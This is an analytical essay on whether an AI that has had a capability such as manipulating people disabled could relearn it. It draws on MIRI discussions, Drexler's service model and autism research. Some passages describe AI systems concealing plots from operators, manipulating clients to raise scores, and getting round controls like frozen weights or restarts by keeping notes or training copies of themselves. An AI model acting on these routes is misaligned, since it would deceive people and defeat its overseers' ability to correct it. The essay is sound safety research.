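# Can a general learner rebuild a capability that was removed from it?

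## What is the argument that a disabled capability would come back?

One proposal for making a powerful AI system safer is to find and disable the part that does something dangerous. Suppose engineers build a large system out of separate components, including a "manipulate humans" module that works out what to say to a person to get a desired reaction. Before the system goes to work, they switch the module off or rig it to always return wrong answers. The system can still design machines or manage a company's accounts, but the engineers hope it can no longer manipulate people.

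Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who trained as a physicist and focuses on the brain's algorithms, thinks this hope is misplaced. He gave his reasons in a comment under *Soares, Tallinn, and Yudkowsky discuss AGI cognition*, a transcript from Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can learn roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) dates the start of the discussion to 18 September 2021.

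Designers cannot supply a module for every skill the system will need, because nobody can list those skills in advance. Byrnes gives the example of repairing a teleportation device that no one has invented yet. The system must therefore also contain what he calls a "core of generality", a component that can teach it skills its designers never put in. Nothing limits that core to skills the designers want. If they turned off the manipulation module, Byrnes wrote, the core "would just build a new 'manipulate humans' capability from scratch", much as he believes some autistic people learn to model others without the usual social instincts. He saw no way to prevent this.

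Byrnes also argued that an AGI would have a reason to learn to manipulate people, not just the ability. By default, he said, it has no leaning for or against learning this skill. But it does have some goal, such as earning money, and manipulation helps with almost any goal. The AGI therefore spends time learning to manipulate, as it would with any other useful skill. For this reason, he thought "unable to manipulate" and "not motivated to manipulate" were less separate than they look, because an agent that has a use for a skill can learn it.

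Byrnes compared three ways to keep a system from manipulating people. Designers can disable the ability by breaking or turning off whatever component carries it. They can withhold information by curating the system's data and surroundings so that it never learns that humans exist and are worth manipulating. Or they can change its motivation by adding a detector that fires whenever the system manipulates someone, or considers doing so, and makes the thought aversive.

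### The engineer that does not model people

Byrnes was joining a discussion already under way between Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work. Yudkowsky had described to Tallinn how an AI system might first plot against its operators openly and later, once it could predict their reactions, hide the plotting. Tallinn asked for a concrete account of how the system would go from open to hidden plotting. In his reply of 25 September, which Bensinger and colleagues reproduce, Yudkowsky said that the system would probably start hiding its plotting earlier if training had rewarded it for modelling agents that model other agents.

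His most obvious example was predicting large bodies of human text, since people who write are often thinking about what other people think. Predicting human Go games in detail could have the same effect, because a player's move may depend on what that player believes the opponent is planning. A system trying to win games against copies of itself would not have to consider a player's beliefs in the same way. He also mentioned social games among artificial agents.

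Developers could perhaps delay the concealment by never giving the system such tasks. Yudkowsky suggested that doing this thoroughly, along with other measures he did not specify, might produce a superhuman engineer that is worse than a chimpanzee at modelling how others react to its actions. He cautioned that withholding the tasks was "not an infallible ward against general intelligence generalizing there" and only avoided pushing the system in that direction. He also thought that, even if the approach worked, the engineer would still plot to kill its operators if developers did nothing else, although it would do so where they could see it.

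Yudkowsky's engineer is never trained to model other people's minds, while Byrnes's system starts with a module for doing so and then loses it. In both cases, a system that can learn unfamiliar things in general could learn to model minds anyway.

The next day Yudkowsky sorted systems into five grades, from one that only repeats what worked before to one that hides its thoughts from inspection. The third grade is an imaginative planner with a long time horizon. The fourth has also deduced that humans exist and how they will respond to signs of plotting. Yudkowsky called the step from the third to the fourth "nearly trivial" compared with the hardest steps between grades. Tallinn agreed and gave the example of a tree search, a program that plays out many possible sequences of moves and keeps those that end well, running on a model of the world that happens to include humans in enough detail.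 Such a program needs no special component for people, because it predicts how an operator will respond to a message by the same procedure it uses to predict how a bridge will respond to a load.

This is the clearest description of a mechanism in the exchange, and it depends heavily on the phrase "in enough detail". A planner without a good model of people has to acquire one, and neither man estimated what that would take. They agreed in their judgement of systems that nobody had built, and they had no measurements to support it.

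People also disagreed about whether a core of generality exists. Tallinn said the main evidence for it was the comparison of humans with chimpanzees. Evolution slightly altered brains fitted to narrow jobs (he called them "banana classifiers") and produced a species that puts rovers on Mars. He found this mostly convincing. Nate Soares of MIRI described the opposing hypothesis, which was his reading of the AI researcher Richard Ngo's view and not his own. It holds that there is no deeply general core, or that practical systems will not find it, or that the developments that matter will come before anyone finds it. On Soares's reading, Ngo counted the success of GPT, OpenAI's series of text-predicting models, as evidence for this hypothesis. A reader of the transcript doubted the core for a different reason. A person can be exceptionally good at design and exceptionally poor at handling other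 people, which suggests that the two talents may not draw on one faculty. Byrnes was answering this reader.

In the same transcript by Bensinger and colleagues, Yudkowsky also considered building a powerful system that generalises less readily than a person does. He argued that developers have to teach a system good conduct on tasks weak enough to be safe, then rely on that conduct carrying over to tasks where a mistake would be fatal. A system that generalises poorly will therefore be less likely to behave well on the dangerous tasks.

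The leading AI systems since 2021 have been language models, which learn by predicting enormous amounts of human writing, which Yudkowsky listed first among tasks to avoid. The practical problem with these models is how to remove a skill they have already learned, and that depends on how they store their skills.

### Networks, weights and training

A language model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation. It takes in text as numbers. The network multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The next layer repeats these steps on the results. The final output is an answer, for example a probability for every word that might come next. A large model has many billions of weights.

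At the outset the weights are random and the answers are noise. Training changes that. A program shows the network an example, measures the error of its answer, and calculates for each weight which small change would reduce the error. In symbols, a weight $w$ becomes

$$w - \eta \,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $L$ is the error and $\eta$ a small number that sets the size of the step. After enough repetitions the network predicts well. No engineer has written a rule for grammar or arithmetic or flattery into it. Whatever the network can do rests on the values of the weights, usually spread over a great many of them, and one weight may contribute to many skills.

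Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training from the finished weights, using a smaller and narrower set of examples. It takes much less computation than the original training because the weights already contain most of what the network needs. If a company fine-tunes a model to refuse certain requests, anyone else who has a copy of the weights can fine-tune it to comply again.

A trained model can also learn without any change to its weights. If a user pastes in the manual for an unfamiliar machine, the model can answer questions about the machine as long as the manual stays in its input. So "the system taught itself a skill" may mean that its weights changed, or only that it gathered the relevant information in its input and used it.

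Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes how Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem resembles a network that starts from random weights and learns during the animal's life. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and sets the goals and rewards that shape the learning. This division helps explain why he would consider switching off a single skill a weak measure, since the procedure that can learn the skill and the goals that made it worth learning would both remain.

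### Modules, capabilities and ways back

A *module* is a part of a system that designers or researchers have marked off and named for a function. The designers in Byrnes's example know where the module is because they built it, but researchers studying a trained network have to find one, and they may misjudge which weights belong to it or miss other functions those weights serve.

A *capability* is what a system can do at a stated level of performance, regardless of which parts produce it. Multiplying three-digit numbers correctly nine times in ten is a capability. Manipulation is harder to define; *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a later post on AI motivation, still lacks a robust definition of it. In practice a tester has to settle for something countable, such as how often the system changes people's minds by deceiving them. The plan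 to switch off the "manipulate humans" module conflates a module with a capability. Engineers can switch off a module, but they want to remove a capability, and how well the first achieves the second depends on how accurate their map of the system is.

*Suppression* is any intervention that stops a capability from showing in behaviour, whether or not it removes the capability's basis. One method is *ablation*, switching off or deleting chosen parts of a network to see what stops working. Another is *unlearning*, further training meant to make a finished model lose particular knowledge or skills. *Data filtering* happens before training, when developers leave material on a subject out of the data so that the model never learns it, and if this works there is no capability to suppress.

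*Removal* is a stricter term, meaning suppression after which a system needs as much training to regain the capability as a comparable system that never had it would need to learn it. Failing every test of a skill doesn't distinguish a model that has lost it in this sense from one that could regain it with a short round of fine-tuning.

A capability that designers have tried to disable can come back in three ways.

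- **Rerouting** is the immediate takeover of the lost function by other existing parts, without new learning. A bookkeeper's spreadsheet crashes, and she adds up the column on paper. If a network reroutes completely, its designers have disabled a module and suppressed nothing.
- **Recovery** is the return of a suppressed capability whose basis was still stored in the system. A man who spoke French as a boy and has not used it for thirty years spends a fortnight in Lyon and finds himself chatting to the neighbours.
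- **Reconstruction** is the new acquisition of the capability from other knowledge, data or experience, with no stored remnant. A cook has lost his grandmother's recipe, which he never learned by heart, and works out a way to make the dish from what he knows about cooking in general.

Byrnes's claim is about rebuilding a capability "from scratch", with no remnant of it left. An experiment in which a deleted skill returns within minutes therefore supports his claim less than it seems to, because the skill may never have been fully removed. The skill's return would still be a problem for whoever tried to delete it.

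### Relearning cost

To tell these cases apart one needs a measure, and the natural one is the *relearning cost*: the data, training steps or time needed to bring a capability back to a stated level. The figure means little alone. Its interest lies in the comparison with a newcomer, a similar system that never had the capability:

$$r = \frac{\text{cost for the system that lost the capability}}{\text{cost for a comparable system that never had it}}$$

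Suppose a model that never learned Portuguese needs 200,000 sentences to reach a certain translation score, and a comparable model that learned Portuguese and then lost it through unlearning needs only 1,000. The ratio $r$ of the second number to the first is 0.005, and most of the Portuguese was presumably still in the weights. If the second model also needed 200,000 sentences, $r$ would be 1 and the unlearning would count as removal. $r$ could also exceed 1 if the unlearning made Portuguese harder to learn than it is for a model that never knew it.

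To judge how much of a skill a learner has kept, a comparable newcomer must have the same related knowledge and lack only the skill in question. For example, someone who has forgotten Portuguese but speaks Spanish will relearn Portuguese quickly, but a Spanish speaker who never knew it will also learn it quickly. Comparing the first person with a monolingual Finn would suggest that she had kept a lot of Portuguese, when she may have kept none. For a large model, a comparable newcomer is expensive to train. The level of skill also matters, because a system may regain a clumsy version with little training but need far more to regain the expert version. The result also depends on who chooses the training examples. An outsider who fine-tunes a model on well-chosen examples has an easier job than a system that must find its own examples while doing other work, and Byrnes had the second situation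 in mind.

Even complete removal does not answer his objection. A ratio of 1 means the system starts where one that never had the skill would start, and a strong general learner may pick the skill up very quickly from there. A system that already writes fluently, understands markets and has read widely in psychology might learn to manipulate people with little effort, even if no trace of the old module remains. The skill will stay away only if it is hard for such a system to learn from scratch, or if something prevents the system from ever relearning it.

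## What has to be true for the system to rebuild it?

Byrnes went in one step from a system that can teach itself new skills to a system that rebuilds the skill its designers disabled. For that step to hold, five things have to be true:

1. The learner is general enough to reach this particular skill.
2. The information that the skill needs is available, in training or in use.
3. Something rewards acquiring the skill, or acquiring something very close to it.
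4. The system has enough time, computation and practice.
5. Nobody keeps blocking the attempt once the module has gone.

To keep the system from rebuilding the capability, the designers need only one of these five conditions to be false, but it has to stay false for as long as the system runs. If all five hold for a few weeks, the system may relearn the capability.

### Reach and information

A chess program that beats every human player will never learn to flatter its opponent, because it only takes in board positions and puts out moves. More training only improves its moves. Even a very general learner has limits that come from how it is built. People can learn law, carpentry and Finnish, but practice won't let them add a million numbers in a second. Learning many skills therefore doesn't show that a system can learn a particular new one. Manipulation is probably within reach of any strong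 system that holds conversations, since it already has the right inputs and outputs and lacks only a good model of the other person.

The system needs information to build that model. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that information missing from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, will be missing from its outputs too. Inference can extend what the system has, but only so far. For example, he said, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. Similarly, a program that designs bridges from load tables and steel prices couldn't infer how people behave, because it has no data on vanity, debt, or what makes a tired official sign a form.

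Language models are at the other extreme, because their training text is full of examples of persuasion, in novels, sales manuals and other people's quarrels. Even if a developer filtered all of that out, the system could still collect data on persuasion while in use, for example by sending a company's reminders about unpaid bills and recording which wording gets customers to pay. Experiments can partly answer how much a system can work out from such scattered material.

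### Rewards for a skill nobody asked for

Training for a narrow task can exclude other skills. Drexler compares this with race cars, which cannot carry a load of passengers, and buses, which will never set a speed record. Skills that a task does not need use computation, so if developers penalize computation, training will tend to exclude those skills. An efficient translation program, for example, will never plan a route for a truck. On this reasoning, a system trained to translate parts catalogues with little computation would not need psychology, so the reward condition would fail.

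The reasoning works only where manipulation is no help with the task, and for many tasks it is a help. Drexler gives the case of a system that advises clients. Suppose that advice $a$ leads to a result worth $V(a)$ if the client follows it and $V_0$ if not, and that the client follows it with probability $p(a)$. If developers score the system on what happens, its expected score is

$$p(a)\,V(a) + \bigl(1-p(a)\bigr)\,V_0.$$

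As long as following the advice is better than ignoring it, the system can raise this score in two ways. It can give better advice, which raises $V(a)$, or it can exaggerate the benefits and hide the risks, which raises $p(a)$. The second is manipulation, and it raises the score even though nobody asked for it.

Drexler would score the system only on $V(a)$, the result if the client follows the advice. The formula then leaves out the probability that the client follows it, so the system isn't rewarded for pushing the client. In practice, some incentive to influence the client may remain, because developers observe that result only for clients who followed the advice. A system could raise its average by frightening off clients who were likely to do badly anyway. Drexler also expects appealing advice to win out over good advice when developers compete on demand for their systems' answers. He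 mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to form supportive emotional relationships with its users and to keep conversations going as long as possible, and he thought it did this very well.

A learner may also acquire a skill that isn't part of any score because the skill helps with something else. Such a skill is *instrumental*. Few clerks or nurses, for example, learn to read just for the sake of reading. Whether an instrumental skill is worth learning depends on how hard it is to learn and how often it will be useful.

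Here is an invented example. A system arranges contracts for a company. Learning to manipulate the people it deals with would take it 100 hours, and the skill would then save it 2 hours on each contract. If learning costs $C$ hours and saves $s$ hours a task, the system breaks even after

$$n = \frac{C}{s} = \frac{100}{2} = 50 \text{ tasks.}$$

The fifty tasks can serve different goals. Thirty could be contracts, fifteen job interviews and five complaints from customers. This is why a system learns a skill with many uses even though learning it is nobody's goal, because almost everything the system does counts towards the fifty. The ability to read medieval land deeds might also save 2 hours per task, but few systems would meet fifty tasks that need it.

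Now suppose the designers delete the system's manipulation module. If the system expects to handle 1,000 contracts, the skill would save it 2,000 hours, and relearning it would take 100. The deletion therefore sets the system back by only 100 hours. To make the skill not worth relearning, the designers would have to raise the learning time above 2,000 hours or give the system fewer than fifty tasks on which the skill is useful. Narrow objectives can do the latter because, as Drexler points out, when an objective is limited in time and scope, remote effects add nothing to its value. A system whose objective covers a single contract has no reason to spend 100 hours learning a skill that would save it 2.

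The system doesn't have to calculate whether learning a skill is worth the effort. A planner might estimate this and decide to learn, and its estimate might be wrong. Ordinary training makes no such estimate. Each update strengthens whatever just raised the score, so a skill has to bring some benefit while it is still half learned. If the first 90 of the 100 hours brought no gain, training by small steps would probably never find the skill, however useful it would eventually be. Persuasion is unlikely to have this problem, since a slightly more persuasive message already gets slightly more replies.

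Drexler also suggests keeping a skill out of a system by supplying it from outside. If a system trains with access to an efficient separate tool, and is under the right pressure to economise, it will not develop its own equivalent. Its operators can also see when it uses the tool. In the contract example, learning the skill would save no time while the tool was available. This approach could give designers the clearly marked module that Byrnes's proposal requires. But once they take the tool away, learning the skill would again save 2 hours a contract, and any further training would reward the system for building a replacement.

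### Practice and interference

Computation is often the easiest part to supply. Manipulation also takes practice, and people are slow to respond. A system that negotiates one merger a year gets feedback on its approach only once a year, so it might not learn much in a decade.

Running many copies speeds this up. If 5,000 copies each hold a one-hour conversation, together they gather as much experience in an hour as a negotiator who talks to people for 2,000 hours a year gathers in two and a half years. Drexler stresses that, unlike in human learning, developers can pool the experience of any number of systems in use and send the result back to all of them as an upgrade. A language model can also practise on another language model that plays the customer, though what it learns may not work on a person.

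Byrnes's designers intervene once, before the system goes to work. Repeated intervention could change the result. Suppose after every 80 hours of work, the operators of the contract system erase everything it has learned. Learning to manipulate takes 100 hours, so the system never acquires the skill, even though the benefit would have been twenty times the effort of learning it. The protection lasts until the operators miss something or a better system can learn the skill in 70 hours.

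### Where the learning would happen

To erase or prevent learning, operators have to know where it takes place. A system built around a neural network can learn in four places. Many developers freeze, or stop changing, a model's weights once they release it, but this prevents only some of the learning.

| Where the system learns | What changes | Do frozen weights prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's training | The weights of the model | Yes, until the developer releases a new version |
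| Reasoning within one task | The text that the model is working on | No, but the result disappears when the task ends |
| Stored notes and tools | Files and programs outside the model | No |
| Training that the system launches itself | The weights of a copy or of another model | No, unless the system lacks the access or the computing power |

Drexler argues that an intelligent system can act without learning. His example is a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a brain defect, but whom we would still call intelligent. An AI system can be in the same state by design, since each released version can be a fixed piece of software. This is a strong argument against the view that a system inevitably gains new abilities as it works.

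The scientist could still work something out in an afternoon and could keep a notebook. A model with frozen weights can likewise learn from its input, though the length of the input limits how much it can learn. This kind of learning is a minor concern in a ten-minute task, but a greater one in a three-month sales campaign, where the system may not need to remember anything afterwards.

Notes and tools remove the time limit. The system could write down which arguments worked on which clients, or write a program that drafts messages in the style that worked best, and use either one next week. Operators have some advantage here because a computer's memory is a separate physical component. Drexler argues that this makes it possible to cleanly separate doing a task from accumulating knowledge, and he lists restarting a system from a saved earlier state among the possible controls. Restarting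 helps only if it also resets every place the system can write to, which is difficult if the system can email a note for itself to somebody's inbox.

A system with a computing budget and permission to run code may also be able to train a model. It could fine-tune a copy of itself, or train a small new network only to choose persuasive wording. Drexler describes developing a capability as building a system that provides it, "a process that need not modify the system that performs the implementation". He is arguing that progress in AI does not require machines that rewrite themselves. The same fact weakens frozen weights as a safeguard, because the original model can stay unchanged while a second model, which it can call on at any time, acquires the skill.

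The developer's own training cannot restore the skill between releases, but it can when the next version is trained. Developers often train that version on records of how people used the last one. If those records include successful manipulation, and the training treats it as good work because it got contracts signed, the skill will come back in the new version, even if no system planned it.

### Is there a general core?

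Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about how far learning one skill brings others with it. In a discussion on 5 September 2021, Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a system that drives red cars well but cannot drive blue ones. The two tasks have so much in common that training on red cars also teaches the system to drive blue ones, whether or not the designer wants it to. The designer might instead try to build a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to. He also pointed out that people have a visual cortex, which handles sight, but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they still design cars. In his view, GPT-3, released in 2020, generalised more widely, and from a simpler design, than even he had argued for in an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

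If manipulation is as similar to engineering as driving a blue car is to driving a red one, blocking it is hopeless and designers can only work on what the system is motivated to do. But the example assumes this similarity, which is the point in dispute. A car's color doesn't affect how it is driven, while predicting how a jealous colleague or a loaded beam will behave involves at least partly different problems. Yudkowsky answered that people prove theorems with abilities they also use to chip stone axes and deal with one another. He told Ngo that someone who understood what these tasks share would find it more plausible that skill at proofs could extend to manipulating people, but admitted that he had not had much luck explaining what they share.

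He also allowed for exceptions. A system might prove a single hard theorem by memorising a vast number of shallow patterns and searching very widely, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He was not sure this would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out. A capability removed from such a system might stay removed, because the system would have little ability to learn anything far from its training.

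Ngo thought that a system trained to prove theorems could become far better at it than any human without having goals about the outside world. Human abilities might occur together because humans evolved while trying to survive, and developers can train AI systems differently. This argument is more about whether a system would be rewarded for rebuilding a capability than about whether it could learn it. The theorem prover might be quite capable of learning to manipulate people, but it would get no reward for doing so.

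The doubts that Soares attributed to Ngo go further. If there is no general core, a system has to learn manipulation largely as a separate subject, and a suppressed skill may not return until somebody trains it again. The same is true of the systems people actually build if a core exists but practical methods do not find it. And if the developments that matter come before anyone finds the core, the suppression has to last only until those developments. Soares also took Ngo to be wary of relying so heavily on Yudkowsky's elegant theory of agents that choose actions by their results. On this reading, Ngo did not see the theory producing surprising applications in many fields, as the conservation of momentum does. Soares guessed that Yudkowsky's confidence did not rest on the theory alone.

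A later essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, takes the general-core view. It expects that systems will at some point start to work really well in domains far beyond their training, and that their alignment will not carry over with their abilities. The essay summarizes this view rather than arguing for it. If the view is right, tests of whether a system can relearn a removed capability would give false comfort. A system could fail to relearn manipulation in every trial, then become able to relearn it after an unrelated increase in general ability.

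Drexler's *Comprehensive AI Services* proposes an alternative to one general agent, in which many systems each perform a limited task, such as translating, designing circuits or criticizing other systems' proposals. General intelligence is the whole collection's ability to develop new services on demand. A learner that could rebuild a lost skill is still present, in the services that develop other services, separate from the products people use. A translation service without a manipulation skill will not acquire one unless a development service builds it. To restrict the skill, the services' owners would have to control what the development services may build and for whom.

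This gives designers more places to inspect and intervene than a single opaque agent would, but Drexler does not claim it solves the problem. He sees no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents. Services that can build any AI system could presumably build a general agent too, and he thinks somebody will probably build one unless others actively prevent it.

Since 2019, developers have moved away from training a separate system for each task. They typically train one large model on very broad data and adapt it to translation, programming and advice. *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* restates the services model for such language models and still treats general intelligence as a property of a flexible system of services. But if the translation and advice services in such a system run on the same broadly trained weights, the translation service may already contain much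 of what it would need to manipulate its users. Its narrowness then depends on its instructions and permissions, which are much easier to change than what the network has learned.

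## Do some people learn to understand others without the usual social instincts?

Byrnes supported his argument about AI by suggesting that some autistic people learn to model others without using social instincts, through the same general learning that would teach them to fix a car engine. He thinks non-autistic people use a set of specific social instincts as well as general learning. If he is right, some people have already done much of what he expects an AI to do after losing its "manipulate humans" module.

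He labelled the whole passage "controversial / according-to-me". He limited it to some autistic people, and thought that other autistic people find the idea of manipulating somebody aversive. The research is about how people work out what someone else thinks, wants or feels, which is more ordinary than manipulation. Autism is a difference in development that affects how people relate to others and to their surroundings. It varies so much between people that results from one group may not hold for another.

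Even if the comparison is sound, it covers only part of the argument. An autistic person who grew up without a social instinct is like a system that never had the relevant part, rather than one that had it removed. The comparison can therefore help show whether general learning can reach this skill by another route, and how much effort that takes, but not how much of a deleted skill remains in a network.

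### Minds and car engines

One reader replied to Byrnes that autistic people typically lack an ordinary *theory of mind*. Scholl and Leslie (1999), in *Modularity, Development and ‘Theory of Mind’*, define theory of mind as the capacity to interpret, predict and explain what others do in terms of their mental states. If you see a woman running along a platform, you assume that she wants to catch a train and believes it is about to leave, even if you know it left ten minutes ago.

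The reader took Byrnes to mean that autistic people understand others without theory of mind, the way one understands an engine. Byrnes answered that he saw no contrast between the two, since understanding either people or engines means building a good model that explains what one observes of them. He did not think a model of people needed special ingredients. He compared the thought "Sally believes the sky is green" with the thought that an engine is not green, but that if it were, the paint would rub off and contaminate the fluid. Both thoughts set up an imaginary world and relate it to the real one.

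The example makes it plausible that reasoning about engines and reasoning about people share a basic operation, but people are harder to model, partly because they form opinions about the person modeling them. A man selling a car may change his price because of what he thinks the buyer has guessed about him. General reasoning can represent this too, but experiments would have to show whether it does so accurately and quickly enough to keep up with a conversation.

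Byrnes was also talking about the general-purpose tools of the human brain. He could imagine other sets of tools that would be good enough for understanding engines but not minds. This is a large qualification for an argument about AI, since a system with such tools could be an excellent engineer and still not understand people. Other researchers doubt that people use a single set of tools for both. Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues, in *Studies of Theory of Mind*, start from the idea that intuitive psychology and intuitive physics are separate adaptations.

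### Theory of mind as a module

Scholl and Leslie argue that theory of mind rests on a module, meaning a part of the mind that has limited access to information from the rest, or whose inner workings the rest cannot access. Their standard example is a visual illusion in which one of two equal lines looks longer. It still looks longer after you measure them, because what you know doesn't affect the part of vision that produces the impression. Modules also tend to be fast, to handle only one kind of information, and to work whether or not you want them to. Brain damage can impair one module and spare others.

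Scholl and Leslie argue that theory of mind has several of these marks. People see intentions in behaviour quickly and without effort, and they can't decide to stop. Scholl and Leslie also cite research, much of it Leslie's own, that traces autism at least partly to an impairment specific to theory of mind. Their claim covers only a core, the concepts of belief, desire and pretence. A barrister's skill in reading a jury, for example, draws on that core but also on much else.

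The rival view, which its supporters call the *theory-theory*, is that children work out how minds operate through the same kind of learning that scientists use. Scholl and Leslie object that scientists agree only after long argument, whereas all typically developing children reach the same basic understanding at about the same age without debate. Leslie had added that they do so largely independently of IQ. Raising a child among people whose minds work in radically different ways could settle the question for both camps, if anyone could run the experiment. The theory-theory predicts that the child would learn this other psychology as easily as ours, but Scholl and Leslie expect that the child would not.

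Byrnes could accept either theory. If the theory-theory is right, every child comes to understand minds through general learning, and there is no special module to switch off. If Scholl and Leslie are right, most people get a head start that general learning does not supply, and it then matters a great deal whether, and how well, people without it still learn to understand others.

### Passing the test by another route

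The classic test is the Sally-Anne task, which LaCroix (2023) describes in *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind*. A child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. A second doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for it. A child who answers "the basket" understands that Sally has a false belief. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave this task to 20 autistic children, 27 typically developing children and 14 children with Down's syndrome. About 85% of the typically developing children and 86% of those with Down's syndrome gave the right answer, but 80% of the autistic children said that Sally would look in the box.

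That left four autistic children who passed. Happe (1995), in *The Role of Age and Verbal-Ability in the Theory of Mind Task-Performance*, looked at whether such children differed in age and verbal ability. Autistic people with higher verbal ability often pass. Some psychologists took their success as proof that they had developed a theory of mind late. Others suspected that they had "hacked out" a solution, much as one might solve a logic puzzle. A person who is told who saw what, and when, can deduce where Sally will look.

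In 2009, Atsushi Senju and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two explanations without asking participants any questions. They showed a film to 19 adults with Asperger syndrome (now part of autism spectrum disorder) and 17 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ. In the film, a puppet hides a ball in one of two boxes while a woman watches from behind a screen. A light and a chime signal that she is about to reach through one of two windows for the ball, and viewers soon learn to look at the right window in advance. Then she turns away, and the puppet moves the ball to the other box and then carries it off. A viewer who tracks what she believes should look at the window over the box where she last saw the ball.

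An eye tracker recorded how long each person looked at the two windows. The researchers turned the times into a score,

$$\text{score} = \frac{t_{\text{correct}} - t_{\text{incorrect}}}{t_{\text{correct}} + t_{\text{incorrect}}},$$

which is 1 for someone who looks only at the correct window and 0 for someone who divides the time equally. The non-autistic adults averaged 0.42 and the autistic adults almost exactly 0. Yet all 19 autistic adults had passed the two standard false-belief tests. Senju's group concluded that they could reason about beliefs when a task called for it, probably through compensatory learning, but did not do so spontaneously. A cruder measure gave weaker support. Thirteen of the 17 non-autistic adults and 8 of the 19 autistic adults looked first at the correct window, and a difference of that size could easily arise by chance in groups so small.

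Byrnes read a report of this kind of result differently, as a matter of motivation rather than capability. The autistic adults had looked equally at both windows, not mostly at the wrong one, and nobody had asked them to pay attention to the woman. He thought they were perhaps looking at the stage set instead. The 2009 measurements count against the simplest version of this explanation, because the autistic adults watched the two windows for no less time than the other group did (2.5 seconds against 1.9) and had correctly anticipated her reach in the practice trials. They did spend less time looking at her face (1.9 seconds against 3.1), but within each group this had no significant relation to the score. It is harder to dismiss his broader point that a person may be able to follow someone's beliefs but not do it without a reason to. Equal looking fits that explanation as well as it fits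 an inability.

The measure has held up poorly. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) repeated the film task in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, first with 48 children aged two to three. They had to exclude 28, nearly all because they had not looked at the right window in the practice trials, and only 7 of the remaining 20 looked first at the correct window in the test. A second attempt with 78 two-year-olds also failed. The replication with 115 adults succeeded, although a surprising number of them also did not anticipate correctly in the practice trials. This confirms how non-autistic adults behave on the task, but the study did not include autistic adults, so it did not test whether the two groups differ.

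In *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?*, Kulke, von Duhn and colleagues tried to replicate four such looking tasks with the original films and procedures, and succeeded with only one. Scores on the tasks did not correlate, although the tasks are supposed to measure the same ability. In a later large replication with young children, Kaltefleiter (2022) got results above chance in one version of the task and below chance in another.

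Researchers in Munich also found that autistic adults at first looked in different places from non-autistic adults, but that the difference disappeared with more experience of the task. Autistic children did not improve in this way, and the researchers suggested that they had not yet developed general-purpose ways of compensating. If that is right, autistic people can learn even the "spontaneous" behaviour through experience, though the same doubts about the measure apply.

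### Compensation and what it costs

Lucy Livingston and Francesca Happé, psychologists at King's College London, have tried to make compensation measurable. *Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders* (Livingston and Happé, 2017) defines it as the processes that improve a person's outward behaviour although the underlying difficulty persists. They took dyslexia as their model because psychologists can measure both reading ability and the underlying difficulty fairly well. Some dyslexic children become good readers and go on to university. Sensitive tests, such as naming pictures at speed, still reveal trouble processing the sounds of language, and these readers slow down under time pressure or in a noisy room. They report recognising words by their meaning, appearance, or similarity to words they know. So they have learned to read in a different way, which works less well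 in some conditions.

Livingston and Happé distinguish shallow from deep compensation. A blind person with a white stick compensates shallowly, avoiding obstacles but getting little of what sight provides. One who has learned echolocation, judging space from the echoes of clicks, compensates deeply and builds up a rich picture of a room. In social life, shallow compensation would be following a rule such as laughing when others laugh, while deep compensation would be working out why the joke was funny, perhaps more slowly than other people do. Byrnes's argument needs something like deep compensation. When Livingston and Happé drew this distinction, nobody had yet tested whether autistic people compensate deeply.

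Livingston, Colvert and colleagues (2018), in *Good social skills despite poor theory of mind*, looked for compensation in 136 autistic adolescents aged 10 to 15. The participants watched four animations in which one triangle tries to influence what another thinks, for instance by coaxing or tricking it, and described what was happening. Raters scored each participant from 0 to 8. Trained observers separately rated each adolescent's social behaviour in a structured one-to-one meeting. Of the 82 who did poorly on the triangles, 42 did well in the meeting, and the researchers called them high compensators. The other 40 did poorly in both.

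| Average | Low compensators | High compensators |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle test (0 to 8, higher is better) | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Social difficulties in the meeting (higher is more) | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Verbal IQ | 84 | 93 |
| Executive function (out of 100) | 75 | 83 |
| Anxiety, by their own report (out of 108) | 23 | 31 |
| Anxiety, by their parents' report (out of 108) | 24 | 27 |

Executive function here means planning, switching between rules and holding back a first response. It and verbal IQ are both general abilities, so we would expect them to matter if people were learning social behaviour by general means. Leslie remarks that typical children acquire their theory of mind largely independently of IQ, and this contrast is the best support for Byrnes in these studies. *Developmental Skills Moderate the Association Between Core Autism Features and Adaptive Behaviour* provides similar evidence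 from younger children. Early social features of autism predicted how well a child later coped with daily life only if the child's general skills were very low. However, an earlier study of nine-year-olds found the link only among children with IQs above 80, which is nearly the reverse.

The groups in the adolescent study also depended on the cut-offs Livingston and colleagues chose. They counted a triangle score as poor if it was no higher than the median of 75 typically developing adolescents. By that standard, at least half of the typically developing group had a poor theory of mind, and most of them presumably got on with their friends without compensating. The high compensators' average was well below the cut-off, which lessens this problem, but it was slightly above the low compensators' average, and the study may have been too small to tell whether that difference was real. A single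 round of testing also cannot show what caused what. Verbal skill may help a child learn social rules, or a child who gets on with people may hear more conversation and so become better with words.

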